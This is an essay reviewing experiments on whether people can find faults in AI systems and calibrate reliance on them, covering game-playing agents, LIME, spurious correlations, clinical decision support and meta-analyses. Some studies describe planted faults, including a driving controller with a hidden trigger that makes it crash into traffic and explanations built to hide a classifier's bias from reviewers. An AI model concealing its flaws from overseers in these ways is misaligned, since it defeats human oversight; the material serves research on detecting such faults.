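In *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022) tested whether people who know a task can find faults in a learned controller. They recruited 65 people with at least ten hours' experience of real-time strategy games, in which players build armies and fight. None had taken a class in AI or machine learning.

The controller, or agent, played a two-player game built from StarCraft 2. Each player has a base at the end of each of two lanes. Each round, players buy buildings that produce three types of soldiers, or they invest in future income. The soldiers march down their lane and attack automatically. A player wins by destroying either of the opponent's bases.

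The agent decides what to buy by looking ahead. It takes its 20 most promising moves and the opponent's 10 most promising replies, and a neural network predicts the battlefield that would follow from each pair. It repeats this for one more round with fewer moves, estimates its chance of winning from each resulting position, and picks the move that does best against the opponent's strongest replies. Participants saw part of this search as a tree showing five of the 20 moves, the predicted positions and the estimated chances of winning. Unlike a heat map, the tree shows the predictions the agent used to decide, although the networks that made them remain opaque.

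The tree contained ten faults. In one, the agent predicted that it would have 21 marines in a lane, but its buildings could supply at most four. In another, a damaged base regained its health, which the rules do not allow. A player can recognise such mistakes without knowing anything about neural networks.

A coin flip assigned each participant to one of two groups. Both groups saw the same tree, but one of them also followed a procedure adapted from the after-action review, a debriefing method that the US Army devised in the 1970s. A facilitator leads it, and one or more assessors do the judging. It has seven steps, and the group repeats steps 3 to 6 for each decision:

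1. The facilitator explains the domain, in this case the rules of the game.
2. The facilitator explains the agent's objective.
3. The facilitator goes over what was supposed to happen.
4. An assessor states what did happen.
5. An assessor describes why it happened.
6. An assessor writes down what they have learned from the decision.
7. At the end, an assessor draws general lessons from all the decisions.

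The control group did much of this too. Everyone received the same tutorial, predicted the agent's next move, watched it, and wrote down what the agent had done. Only the review group then had to say why the agent had done it and what they would change. They answered the same questions again for every problem they reported in the tree. They also had to finish one row of the tree before starting another, and could label each problem.

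| | Structured review (33 people) | Control group (32 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported per person | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Recall: share of the ten faults found | 23% | 8% |
| Precision: share of reports that identified a fault | 18% | 12% |

The scoring gave partial credit to people who located a fault but did not describe it correctly, and a second report of the same fault lowered precision. The review group did better on all ten faults. It also had higher precision, so it did not find more faults simply by reporting everything.

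Khanna and colleagues write that reviewers were almost six times as likely to find a given fault. That figure is a ratio of odds, which is larger than the ratio of probabilities. If 60% of one group and 20% of another find a fault, the first group is three times as likely to find it, but its odds (60 to 40, against 20 to 80) are six times as high. The review roughly tripled the share of faults found.

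Since the explanations were the same, the difference must come from the procedure, but it is less clear which part of it mattered. The review group spent significantly longer on the task, although the control group could also have taken up to 40 minutes on each of the two decisions. Reviewers whose labels referred to the game, to arithmetic or to the agent's reasoning tended to score higher, but better players may write better labels. A control group that had to spend the same time without the questions would help to separate the effect of the extra time from the effect of the questions.

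Even the reviewers missed most of the faults. A typical reviewer submitted 13 reports, which together identified about two of the ten. If five reviewers searched independently and each had a 23% chance of finding a given fault, at least one of them would find it 73% of the time. With the control group's 8% chance, the figure is 34%. Both figures are optimistic because they treat all faults as equally hard to find. The researchers had exaggerated nine of the ten faults because people in pilot trials could rarely find some of them at their natural size. In the tenth, the prediction was off by a single marine, and nobody in the control group found it.

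The experiment supports only part of the argument from incompleteness. People without training in machine learning applied their knowledge of the game to the agent's reasoning. But the researchers had found the faults with scripts that searched for violations of the game's rules, so a program could catch all of them. The participants also knew that the agent would lose and that their task was to find problems, while an operator reviewing a controller with a good record has neither clue.

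The same laboratory had earlier tried to help people by improving the explanation itself. Dodge, Anderson and colleagues (2021), in *From "no clear winner" to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process*, describe an experiment in which 124 people watched an agent choose which of four areas to attack. One group saw heat maps, one saw bars showing the rewards the agent expected, one saw both, and one saw no explanation. Only the people who saw both described the agent's reasoning significantly better than those who saw neither. In all four groups, people's success at predicting the agent's next move varied widely from one decision to another, and there was no sign of improvement with practice.

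In a smaller study with 22 people, half saw the kind of search tree described above and half saw an agent that did not look ahead. The group with the tree made 48 comments that drew on the explanation, nine of which reported a fault or a confusing explanation. The other group made 20 such comments, four of which reported one of these problems. Dodge and colleagues noticed that participants had to invent a way to study the agent while trying to understand it, which led the researchers to the structured review. None of these studies compares a better explanation with a better procedure on the same faults, so they cannot show which helps more.

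### Developers reading the same kind of tree

Several of the same researchers had already used the tree on their own agent. *Identifying Reasoning Flaws in Planning-Based RL Using Tree Explanations* (Lam, Lin and colleagues, 2021) describes how three developers of the software and two designers of the agent spent about four hours looking for faults. The agent probably played the game better than most people with some experience of it, so the five could not expect to spot bad moves just by watching.

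A single tree can contain thousands of possible futures, so they needed a way to choose where to look. They collected 13 games that the agent had lost. They learned little from the early rounds, because every move seemed about equally good. They had more success with moments just before the agent's estimated chance of winning dropped sharply, and with decisions where the estimates differed greatly between moves.

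They found several faults there. The agent predicted that bases would regain health and that the opponent would field soldiers it had no building to produce. In one case the agent predicted that its own base would be destroyed, which ends the game, but it went on planning and estimated some chance of winning from a position that could not exist. Two nearly identical moves also led to opposite predictions about which enemy base would fall.

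After they noticed a base healing, which should be impossible, they wrote a script to look for other cases. It found them in four of six lost games, at the decision just before the defeat. The rule that bases never heal is easy to check, but someone had to think of checking it. Reading led them to suspect the fault, and an ordinary test then measured how often it occurred, as suggested earlier for an auditor.

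The case study had no comparison group, and the people who read the tree had built the agent, so the results are weak evidence of what an outside expert would find. Nobody knew how many faults the tree contained, so the share they caught is unknown. Lam and colleagues also did not retrain the agent to see whether removing the faults would improve its play. Their method depends on an agent that plans in terms people understand, such as soldiers and buildings. A network that plans with internal signals it developed during training would produce a tree that nobody could check against the rules.

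### Choosing what to watch

People can also search for faults by asking to see particular behaviour. *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) describes a tool for searching a library of recorded clips of a simulated car on a highway. The user picks from menus how a clip should begin and end and what should happen in between. For example, the car might start in lane 1 behind another vehicle and finish in lane 4. The tool translates the request into a logical formula and returns clips that satisfy it. The tool treats the controller as a black box, so this is a form of testing, but the user chooses each test after seeing the results of the last one.

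The researchers planted a fault by joining two controllers. The first drove normally until the car was in lane 2 with another car below it on the screen. Then the second took over and tried to hit surrounding traffic. Thirteen graduate students who had taken a course in AI or machine learning tried to work out what triggered the change. They watched two clips of the fault, learned that the car was trying to collide with others, and wrote down their guesses. Eight then used ASQ-IT to test their guesses, while the other five used HIGHLIGHTS, a program that selects clips of moments it rates as important.

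Four of the eight ASQ-IT users identified the exact trigger, compared with one of the five HIGHLIGHTS users. With groups this small, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in ASQ-IT's favour nearly a third of the time.

After the two clips, four of the five HIGHLIGHTS users had the right trigger among their guesses, but three of them later replaced it with a vaguer answer. Only two of the eight ASQ-IT users had guessed it by then. HIGHLIGHTS users watched an average of 47 clips, against 30 for ASQ-IT users, but they could not request one that would prove a guess wrong. One of them said that, for this reason, even a hundred more videos would not help. ASQ-IT users could request clips of the car in lane 2 without a neighbour, or with a neighbour in a different lane, and see whether it still lost control.

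The fault suited the tool because its trigger was a combination of two items on the tool's menus. Users asked for a way to specify the car's speed, which the menus did not offer, so they could not have isolated speed with a query if it had been the trigger. The library contains only what happened during recording, so users could not have found a trigger that never occurred there. The task was also easier than an operator's because the participants already knew that there was a fault and what it looked like.

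Amitai and colleagues also tested whether people with no training in logic could use the menus. They recruited 40 people online and analysed the answers of 38, who matched requests to clips and to written descriptions. Success rates were about 90% on four of the six questions. Most errors came from confusing "behind" with "in front of", or from ignoring the condition on the middle of the clip. This shows that laypeople can use the tool, but the study did not test whether they could find a fault by using it.

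### Wolves, snow and faults that nobody suspects

*Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, contains the best-known demonstration that explanations can expose a fault. The paper introduced LIME, which explains a model's answer after the fact by varying the input, recording how the answer changes, and fitting a simple model that imitates the original near that input.

The researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. The classifier learned to predict "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture, whatever the animal looked like. The researchers then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had all taken a course in machine learning. The classifier was wrong about two of the pictures, a husky in snow and a wolf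 without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked. They then saw the same pictures with LIME's explanations, which highlighted the parts of each image that mattered to the prediction, and answered the same questions again.

The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow rose from 12 to 25. No group took a second look without explanations, and people who are asked the same question twice may infer that they missed something the first time. The two mistakes were also a strong clue, since nearly half the students mentioned snow before seeing any explanation. Still, a second look alone seems unlikely to account for 13 more people naming the right feature.

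Another experiment in the paper used a fault that nobody had planted. The researchers trained a classifier to tell whether messages in online discussion groups were about Christianity or atheism. It relied partly on message headers and writers' names, and it scored 94.0% on held-out messages but only 57.3% on websites about the same subjects. A version trained without many of these clues scored lower on the messages, at 88.6%, but higher on the websites, at 69.0%, so anyone choosing between the two by their scores on held-out messages would have picked the one that did worse on the websites.

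Workers recruited online saw explanations of both classifiers' decisions, and most correctly judged which would do better in the real world. In a follow-up, other workers removed words that they thought the worse classifier should not use. Each round used new workers and took 3.6 minutes on average, so each final classifier needed about 11 minutes of work over three rounds. The retrained classifiers were much more accurate on the websites. Neither task required expertise in machine learning, because anyone can see that a writer's name is poor evidence of what a message is about.

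Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) reported a much less encouraging result in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained some image classifiers to rely on an irrelevant signal, such as a small text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. They warned only some of the participants that the classifier might depend on irrelevant signals.

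Participants saw either the predictions alone or one of three kinds of explanation: heat maps, concept scores or the training pictures that had most affected a decision. Concept scores measured how much the classifier depended on a feature that someone had defined in advance, such as stripes. The table gives the median answer on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

| What people saw | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
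|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heat maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, none of the explanations led people to reject the faulty classifier. Heat maps and concept scores lowered the median answer from 4 to 3, but 3 is the middle of the scale, and someone deciding whether to deploy a system might easily go ahead with that answer. With a warning, only people who saw concept scores rejected the faulty classifier. Those who saw only predictions were more willing to recommend it than the sound one, so the warning was of little use without something to check it against.

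Tests without participants suggest why the heat maps helped so little. Adebayo and colleagues trained a network to estimate age from X-rays of hands, after adding a hospital's tag to every image of a child who had not reached puberty. When an X-ray contained the tag, the heat maps highlighted it. But an engineer who doesn't suspect the tag has no reason to choose such an image, and heat maps of other images won't reveal it. The heat maps did poorly with the blurred background even when the researchers knew to look for it.

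The heat maps also raised false alarms. When a sound network received an X-ray with a tag, the maps still highlighted the tag to some degree, although adding it hardly ever changed the network's answer. An engineer who suspected the tag might therefore wrongly reject a network that ignored it. The researchers had a better check, which they had used to decide which networks were faulty. They added the tag to other images and counted how often the answer changed to the class associated with it. This happened more than 85% of the time in the faulty networks and less than 10% of the time in the sound ones. Anyone who already suspects a particular signal can run this test without an explanation of the network's answers.

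Nobody warned the students in the wolf experiment about snow either, but differences between the two experiments may explain the different results. The students saw the classifier make two revealing mistakes, and the researchers asked them directly how it worked. Snow is also easier to notice and describe than a blurred background, because it fills much of a photograph and has an obvious name. And naming a feature the classifier may be using requires less certainty than refusing to recommend the classifier. Explanations seem to work best when the fault is visible in the examples people look at and they are already wondering how the system decides.

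*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion and argues that some after-the-fact explanations may be effective against unsuspected faults. It proposes a way to score any type of explanation by how well it can expose such faults. A good score would show that the explanations contain the necessary information, but a study with participants would be needed to show whether people notice it.

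### Explanations that hide a fault

An explanation can also remove a suspicion that people would otherwise have. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, showed this with 47 law students who knew at least something about how judges decide on bail. The students first said which of 37 facts about defendants a program should or should not use to predict whether someone would flee or commit another crime. They objected most to race and gender, and most wanted the program to consider earlier jail terms and missed court dates.

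The researchers then built a classifier designed to be unacceptable. Its if-then rules used race and gender but ignored jail terms and missed court dates. They also produced three explanations of it, each a different list of rules that agreed with the classifier on 97% to 99% of cases. They divided 41 of the students into four groups. One group saw the classifier's own rules, and each of the other groups saw one of the explanations. The students said whether they would trust the classifier enough to deploy it.

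| Rules shown to the students | Race and gender | Jail terms and missed court dates | Would deploy the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier's own rules | included | left out | 9% |
| Explanation | included | included | 10% |
| Explanation | left out | left out | 70% |
| Explanation | left out | included | 88% |

Each group had only about ten people, so the percentages are rough, but the gap between 9% and 70% is too large to be due to chance. The misleading explanations were possible because other facts about a defendant are correlated with race and gender, the same problem that arose with COMPAS. A high rate of agreement therefore did not protect the students from being misled. A warning that the explanations showed correlations rather than causes did not protect them either.

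This experiment compares reading a system's actual rules with reading an account of them, and it supports Rudin's advice to read the rules. Almost everyone who read the rules rejected the classifier. But the students had already named race and gender as faults, so the result does not show that they would have noticed an unfamiliar one. The researchers also designed the explanations to mislead, using the students' own answers about what they wanted to see. The experiment therefore shows what a dishonest supplier could do, but does not measure how often ordinary explanations mislead by accident.

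People can also misjudge a classifier when they read the actual rules it uses. Suppose a court adopted the most popular explanation as its classifier. The rules would be readable, and 88% of these students might well approve of them, but they would still give the same prediction as the rejected classifier for about 98 defendants in 100. The students were judging which facts the rules mentioned, and race can still affect predictions when the rules don't mention it. Finding that effect would require comparing the predictions for different groups of defendants.

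Lakkaraju and Bastani gave the remaining six students a program that let them explore different explanations, for instance by asking how the classifier treated defendants of different races. Only one of the six trusted the classifier. Six people are too few for a firm conclusion, but the result is consistent with the ASQ-IT study, where users did better when they could ask the tool their own questions. This approach depends on users knowing which questions to ask, as the law students did.

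Expertise in machine learning does not prevent misreading either. *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), by Kaur and colleagues, examined how data scientists use two standard tools. One builds readable models like the wind farm's controller, with a curve for each input. The other, SHAP, is an after-the-fact method that divides the credit for a prediction among the inputs. The researchers interviewed six data scientists about common problems in their work, watched 11 others use the tools to look for such problems, and surveyed 197 more to see how widespread the difficulties were.

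Jude (2020), summarizing the study, notes that the data scientists tended to trust the tools too much. The study covered both readable models and explained ones, so this finding matters for the choice between them. Even a curve that shows exactly what a model computes can mislead someone who takes a clear display as a sign that the model is sound. The structured review may help, since it makes people state what they expect before they see what the system did, but Khanna and colleagues gave that step to both groups and so did not measure its effect.

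### Following a rule and judging it

In some studies of readable controllers, people apply the controller's rules but are not asked to look for faults. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (October 2025) reports a study with 30 people trained in reinforcement learning. They received a decision tree distilled from a neural network and worked out which action it would produce in situations from the game Ms. Pac-Man. The researchers recorded their speed and accuracy, and after four trials the participants rated their trust in the tree from 1 to 5.

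This belongs to Doshi-Velez and Kim's middle level of evaluation, and the difference between predicting a system's choice and judging it is especially large here. The tree first checks whether feature 12 is at most 14,173.283, and the researchers acknowledge that their features have no explicit meaning. A participant can predict the tree's choice by comparing numbers and following the branches, but even an expert player could not tell whether that choice would send Ms. Pac-Man into a ghost, because nothing in the tree refers to ghosts.

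A trust rating is also hard to interpret when every participant sees the same system. The law students' trust rose to 88% because the explanation concealed the classifier's faults, so that explanation would have scored better than an accurate one in a study that counted higher trust as success. The researchers could learn more from the same 30 people by giving half of them a tree that is written in terms of ghosts and pellets but has a planted fault. If the ratings were equally high for both trees, the participants' trust would not depend on whether the controller worked well.

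## Experiments in which people decide case by case whether to follow a system

In the experiments above, people examined a system before anyone relied on it. Users of a deployed system mostly see one recommendation at a time, sometimes with an explanation, and must accept or override each one. Over-reliance means accepting a wrong recommendation, and under-reliance means overriding a right one. When trust is warranted, people accept right recommendations much more often than wrong ones.

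A single accuracy score can hide whether they do. Suppose a system answers yes-or-no questions and is right in a share q of cases. People accept a share a of its right answers and override a share o of its wrong ones. The people are then right in a share

qa + (1 − q)o

of cases. If the system is right 90% of the time, and people accept 80% of its right answers and override half of its wrong ones, they are right 77% of the time. Now add an explanation that is merely persuasive and raises acceptance of every answer by ten percentage points. Accuracy rises to 85%, although people now catch only 40% of the mistakes. An experiment that measured only accuracy would count this explanation as a success.

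### Pricing apartments with a visible formula

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested whether seeing how a model works helps people use it. They ran four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online and registered their hypotheses in advance. Participants estimated what apartments on New York's Upper West Side had sold for, with help from a model that anyone could work through on paper:

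price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000.

Some people saw this formula and its answer, while others saw only the answer. Some had a version with eight features instead of two, again either visible or hidden. After rounding, both versions gave the same price for every apartment but one, so nearly all differences in behaviour must come from how the researchers presented the model.

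The first experiment had 1,250 participants, about a fifth of whom had no model. Everyone practised on 10 apartments and learned the real price of each. They then priced 12 more without feedback. For each of these, people with a model guessed the model's prediction, saw the actual prediction, and gave their own estimate.

The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms. The researchers invented the twelfth, which has one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The formula values it at $1,516,000, but would value it at $816,000 if it had one bathroom.

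People predicted the model's answers best when they could see the two-feature formula and worst when they could see the eight-feature one, where their average error was $129,000 larger. Seeing the formula therefore helped only when it was short.

On ordinary apartments, the model was more accurate than the participants, so they would have done best to copy its predictions. But people who saw the short formula followed it no more closely than people who had the hidden eight-feature model. The average errors of the four groups with a model differed by at most $16,000, or about 1% of the average price. People with the short formula said they were slightly more confident in the model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but the second experiment found no significant difference in confidence.

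On the two odd apartments, everyone who had a model gave higher prices than people without one. The eleventh apartment sold for $649,000, but the two-feature model priced it at $1,190,000, and people with no model estimated its price most accurately. For the invented apartment, people who could see a formula stayed closer to the model's inflated price than people who could not, and the estimates of those with the short formula averaged $1.48 million.

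We can compare the size of this effect across experiments by using the published test statistics to express each gap in standard deviations of people's answers. A positive number means that people who saw the formula corrected the model's error less.

| Experiment | What was different | Gap, 726 square feet | Gap, 350 square feet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original design | 0.19 | |
| 2 | All prices cut to a tenth | 0.34 | |
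| 3 | People priced every apartment before seeing the model | 0.01 | |
| 4 | People did not guess the model's answer | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| 4 | The same, with a warning about odd apartments | 0.00 | 0.16 |

The gap is about $37,000 in the first experiment and about $7,000 in the second, for an apartment that the model priced at $150,000. These effects are modest. If we picked one person who had seen the formula and one who hadn't, the first would have stayed closer to the model's price about 55% to 60% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. But the researchers had expected a visible formula to help people catch the error, and it made them less likely to catch it.

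### Why the formula got in the way

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two reasons. The first is information overload. People looking at a formula may pay less attention to the apartment and overlook its strange layout. The second is anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to stay near a number already in view. In the first two experiments, people gave their final estimate while looking at their own guess of the model's answer. Those who knew the formula guessed that answer accurately, so for the odd apartment they were looking at a number that was too high. Those who couldn't see the formula wrongly assumed that the model would allow for the layout, so they guessed lower and had a better anchor.

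The third experiment changed the order by having its 1,000 participants price all 12 apartments before they heard of any model, then revise their estimates after seeing the model's answers. The gap disappeared, perhaps because pricing an apartment alone makes people study it. But the researchers did not randomly assign some people to guess first, so the evidence is a comparison between separate experiments. Those experiments also differed in the anchor, because people in the third could see their own first price while revising it.

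The fourth experiment had 800 participants, used only the two-feature model, and left out the step in which participants guessed the model's answer. The gap remained, so anchoring on that guess cannot fully explain it. Half the participants saw a red message when an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The message lowered their estimates for these apartments by about a third of a standard deviation. Among people who saw it, showing the formula made no difference for one of the unusual apartments, and for the other the remaining gap was small enough to be due to chance.

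This fits the idea that the formula had distracted people, but the message both drew their attention to the unusual layout and included an instruction to take it into account. An instruction that leads everyone to lower the price could narrow the gap whatever caused it. Such a warning requires a way to recognise unusual cases. The researchers propose training a second model to do this, which might flag a tiny apartment with three bathrooms but could miss an ordinary-looking case that the first model gets wrong.

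The formula did help the researchers, who saw that it would overvalue extra bathrooms and used this flaw to design the odd apartments. They say this would have been harder with an opaque model. The participants had the same formula and could have drawn the same conclusion, but their task was to price apartments. Unlike the structured review of the game-playing agent, the experiments did not make them question each decision.

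### Clinicians given faulty advice

The argument from incompleteness depends on experts, but people recruited online have no special knowledge of Manhattan property. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested clinicians on a task from their own work. According to The Hospitalist, a publication for hospital doctors, the trial involved 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 American states. They read descriptions of nine patients with acute respiratory failure and assessed each patient for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

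Six of the assessments came with predictions from an AI model, and some of the models had a deliberate, systematic bias. Jabbour and colleagues randomly assigned about half of the clinicians to also see explanations, which were images marking what the model had relied on. Standard predictions with explanations raised clinicians' accuracy by 4.4 percentage points compared with no AI. Biased predictions lowered it by 11.3 points, and the explanations did not prevent this drop.

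The images highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Clinicians know that weak bones are not evidence of pneumonia, so they could have recognized the fault from the images and rejected the advice. The heat maps in Adebayo's experiment were also ineffective when nobody had warned the participants about a fault.

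If a share b of the AI's predictions is biased, these two figures give an average change in accuracy of 4.4(1 − b) − 11.3b, so the AI lowers accuracy on average when b exceeds 28%. A hospital with only a few biased predictions might therefore see its overall accuracy rise while diagnoses got worse for one group of patients, such as those over 80.

Diagnoses can be scored as right or wrong, but experts often disagree about treatment. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) studied treatment decisions for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors treating it have to choose doses of intravenous fluid and of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The advice came from the AI Clinician, a system trained by reinforcement learning on the records of 17,083 intensive-care patients.

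In this experiment, 86 doctors with a median of 11 years of clinical experience each prescribed for 16 patients. For some patients they had no help, and for others they saw what other doctors had prescribed, the AI's recommended doses, or those doses with an explanation that ranked the inputs by importance. The AI's recommendation shifted the fluid dose by an average of 90 millilitres an hour without an explanation and 85 with one. The vasopressor dose shifted by the same amount either way.

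The explanation therefore added nothing to the influence of the advice. Some doctors commented that the inputs it ranked highly did not seem physiologically plausible. This could have been a reason to distrust the advice, but the experiment could not show whether distrust was justified, because nobody knows the right dose for these patients. The doctors' ratings of the explanations' usefulness did not predict how closely they followed the explained advice, so a hospital that asked its staff whether explanations helped would learn little about their effect on prescriptions.

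The same team then compared safe and unsafe advice in a more realistic setting. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (2024), Nagendran, Festor and colleagues simulated an intensive-care room with a mannequin as the patient, a monitor, a paper chart and an experimenter playing the nurse. Nineteen physicians wearing eye-tracking glasses examined the patient, prescribed doses, saw a recommendation from an invented AI system, and could then change their doses. The screen showed four explanations at once: similar cases from the training data, the estimated advantage of the recommended dose, an estimate concerning mortality, and the importance of each input.

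The physicians looked at the AI screen more often when the recommendation was unsafe, an average of 962 times compared with 704 in safe scenarios. Almost all of the extra looks were at the recommendation itself. They looked at each explanation an average of 94 times in unsafe scenarios and 75 times in safe ones, but a sample of 19 people is too small to establish that difference. These physicians had already chosen a dose, so they could notice that the recommendation was strange without reading the explanations.

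Participants who noticed the problem still did not always prescribe far from the unsafe dose. Their final vasopressor prescriptions were far from the unsafe recommendations and close to the safe ones. Their final fluid prescriptions were about equally far from both, differing by 155 millilitres an hour from the unsafe recommendations and 171 from the safe ones. These distances are only a rough sign of acceptance, because they also depend on how extreme each recommendation was.

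### Explanations that increase agreement

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal and colleagues reported that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's advice whether it was correct or wrong. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) supports this finding only for correct advice, where explanations in ordinary language raised acceptance from 69.9% to 74.6%. People overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

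The experiment also scored appropriate reliance, which combines accepting right advice and overriding wrong advice. Explanations improved this score by two to four percentage points, but this is weak evidence of better judgement. Explanations raised the score by 4.7 points where the advice was right and lowered it by 2.3 points where it was wrong, so by the formula at the start of this section, the combined score improves whenever the advice is right more than a third of the time. The paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

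An explanation may have opposing effects on the same person. *Unveiling the Hidden Layer* reports an experiment in which explanations directly reduced how often consulting an AI did harm. But they also made people trust the AI's competence more and see it as more responsible for the result, and both changes were linked to more harm. The researchers separated these effects with a statistical model rather than by varying trust directly, so the causes are less certain than in the apartment experiments.

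*Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) summarises research finding that explanations can reduce over-reliance if they make checking advice easier, or more worthwhile, than trusting it. This may help explain the failures above. The apartment formula lets people check the model's arithmetic, which was always correct. It does not show them what a third bathroom is worth in a tiny apartment, which is where the model went wrong. A list of important inputs gives an intensive-care doctor even less to check, because it does not show how the inputs lead to the dose.

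### Combining the results of many experiments

On the overall evidence, explanations add little to the advice itself. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled studies of decision support and found that people performed better with explained AI advice than with no support, but only slightly better than with unexplained advice. The type of explanation made no significant difference by itself. Studies with a higher risk of bias reported larger gains, so even the small average benefit may be an overestimate.

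Medical imaging shows the same pattern. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reviews studies of explanations for clinicians and rates only eight, about 16%, as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans and were right 82.5% of the time without AI. Seeing the AI's predictions raised their accuracy to 87.7%. Adding heat maps raised it to 88.5%, but this further gain was not statistically significant.

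An earlier meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) used a higher standard, comparing people working with AI against whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. In 74 studies, the combination did worse on average, and explanations did not change that. The AI may still have helped people. For example, if doctors are right 70% of the time alone, an AI is right 90% of the time, and doctors using the AI are right 80% of the time, the AI has helped the doctors, but always following the AI would have produced more right answers.

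In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-analysed the same 74 studies. They suspected that the results were poor partly because participants had no chance to learn in which cases the AI was reliable. The typical study had a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only ten of the 74 studies gave this feedback in any condition.

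When the AI explained its advice, results differed greatly between studies with and without feedback. Without feedback, people given explained advice did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. With feedback, they did 0.30 better than that benchmark, though the range of plausible values ran from −0.18 to 0.48. When the AI gave no explanations, feedback made no clear difference. This may be because explanations give people a pattern to learn from. A doctor who sees that an AI relied on bone density, and then learns that the diagnosis was wrong, may recognise the same mistake next time.

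The evidence for this is still weak. Only 24 of the 370 results compared came from conditions with both explanations and feedback, and none of the studies randomly assigned feedback. Studies that provide feedback may differ in other ways, although the direction of the effect held when the researchers controlled for other study features one at a time. The apartment experiments also show that practice with feedback is not enough if the practice cases don't reveal the model's fault. Participants learned the true prices of ten apartments, but none had the odd layout that the model mispriced.

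### Trials with better results

Designers can try to reduce over-reliance on an AI by explaining it or by making people weigh the evidence for themselves (*Show me the evidence*, 2026). One way to do the latter is cognitive forcing, which interrupts people's quick acceptance of the AI's answer, for example by requiring them to commit to a judgement before they see it.

In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, a simulation with safe and unsafe AI advice, physicians prescribed before seeing the AI's recommendation but still changed at least one dose afterward in 105 of 228 trials (46%). Some of these changes were presumably improvements, so the figure does not measure over-reliance. Physicians whose first prescriptions were far from the group's average were not significantly more likely to accept unsafe advice, so a hospital could not easily use unusual prescribing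 to identify the physicians most at risk of being misled.

A trial by Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, published in October 2026 as *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, gives a more favourable picture of experts. The researchers first checked an AI system against the records of 6,928 patients. Its recommendations were better overall than what the original doctors had done, but significantly worse in complex cases. The researchers then gave 228 American critical-care physicians six complex decisions to make, with one of three types of advice.

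Physicians who saw a simple recommendation chose the best treatment 56.3% of the time, compared with 31.8% if they had always followed the AI. Even if they accepted every good recommendation, they must have replaced at least 36% of the poor ones with the best treatment. This comparison doesn't show whether they did better than they would have without the AI.

The result also casts some doubt on the idea that people should do more of the reasoning themselves, since physicians who received a less prescriptive type of advice chose the best treatment only 42.9% of the time. Physicians may find a definite recommendation easier to compare with their own plan and reject. The physicians in this trial coped with poor advice much better than Jabbour's clinicians did, but it is hard to say why because the trials differed in the task, the specialists and the kind of error.

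Explaining the system before people start using it may work better than explaining each decision. In two experiments reported in *Knowing (Not) to Know*, domain experts made a series of predictions and could hand any of them over to an AI. Experts who first received an explanation of the AI's overall logic became better at judging their own ability at the task, so they handed over more cases and chose more effectively which ones. They could compare their own reasoning with the explanation and study it before they had to decide any cases. But the experiments measured how well people divided the work with the AI, not whether they could find faults in it.

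### Conditions the experiments leave out

People have little time in most of these experiments. The intensive-care doctors in the first sepsis study spent about 80 seconds on each patient, and those in the eye-tracking study spent about five minutes. In the first apartment experiment, people had at most an hour for the instructions and 22 apartments, which allows less than three minutes per apartment. Real users may be just as hurried, but they see the same system for months and may learn how it tends to behave.

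The participants are often laypeople with little at stake. Those in the apartment experiments received a flat fee regardless of how careful their estimates were. Doctors who treat invented patients also face no consequences, and they cannot watch how a patient responds over several hours or ask a colleague. Nobody knows whether greater responsibility would make participants examine explanations more closely or lead them to defer to the system.

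Some studies also leave out wrong advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* tested only cases in which the AI was right, to keep the study short. When the AI is always right, more agreement always means more accuracy, so the study cannot show whether explanations help people judge advice or simply persuade them to follow it.

Other studies include wrong advice but may give people no way to recognise it. Hullman and colleagues, whom Berger and colleagues cite, argue that in many experiments even an ideally rational participant could not work out the right response from the information provided. Failing such an experiment therefore doesn't show that people reason badly. This criticism applies less to the experiments with the biased diagnoses, where the images pointed to an irrelevant feature, and the apartment with three bathrooms.

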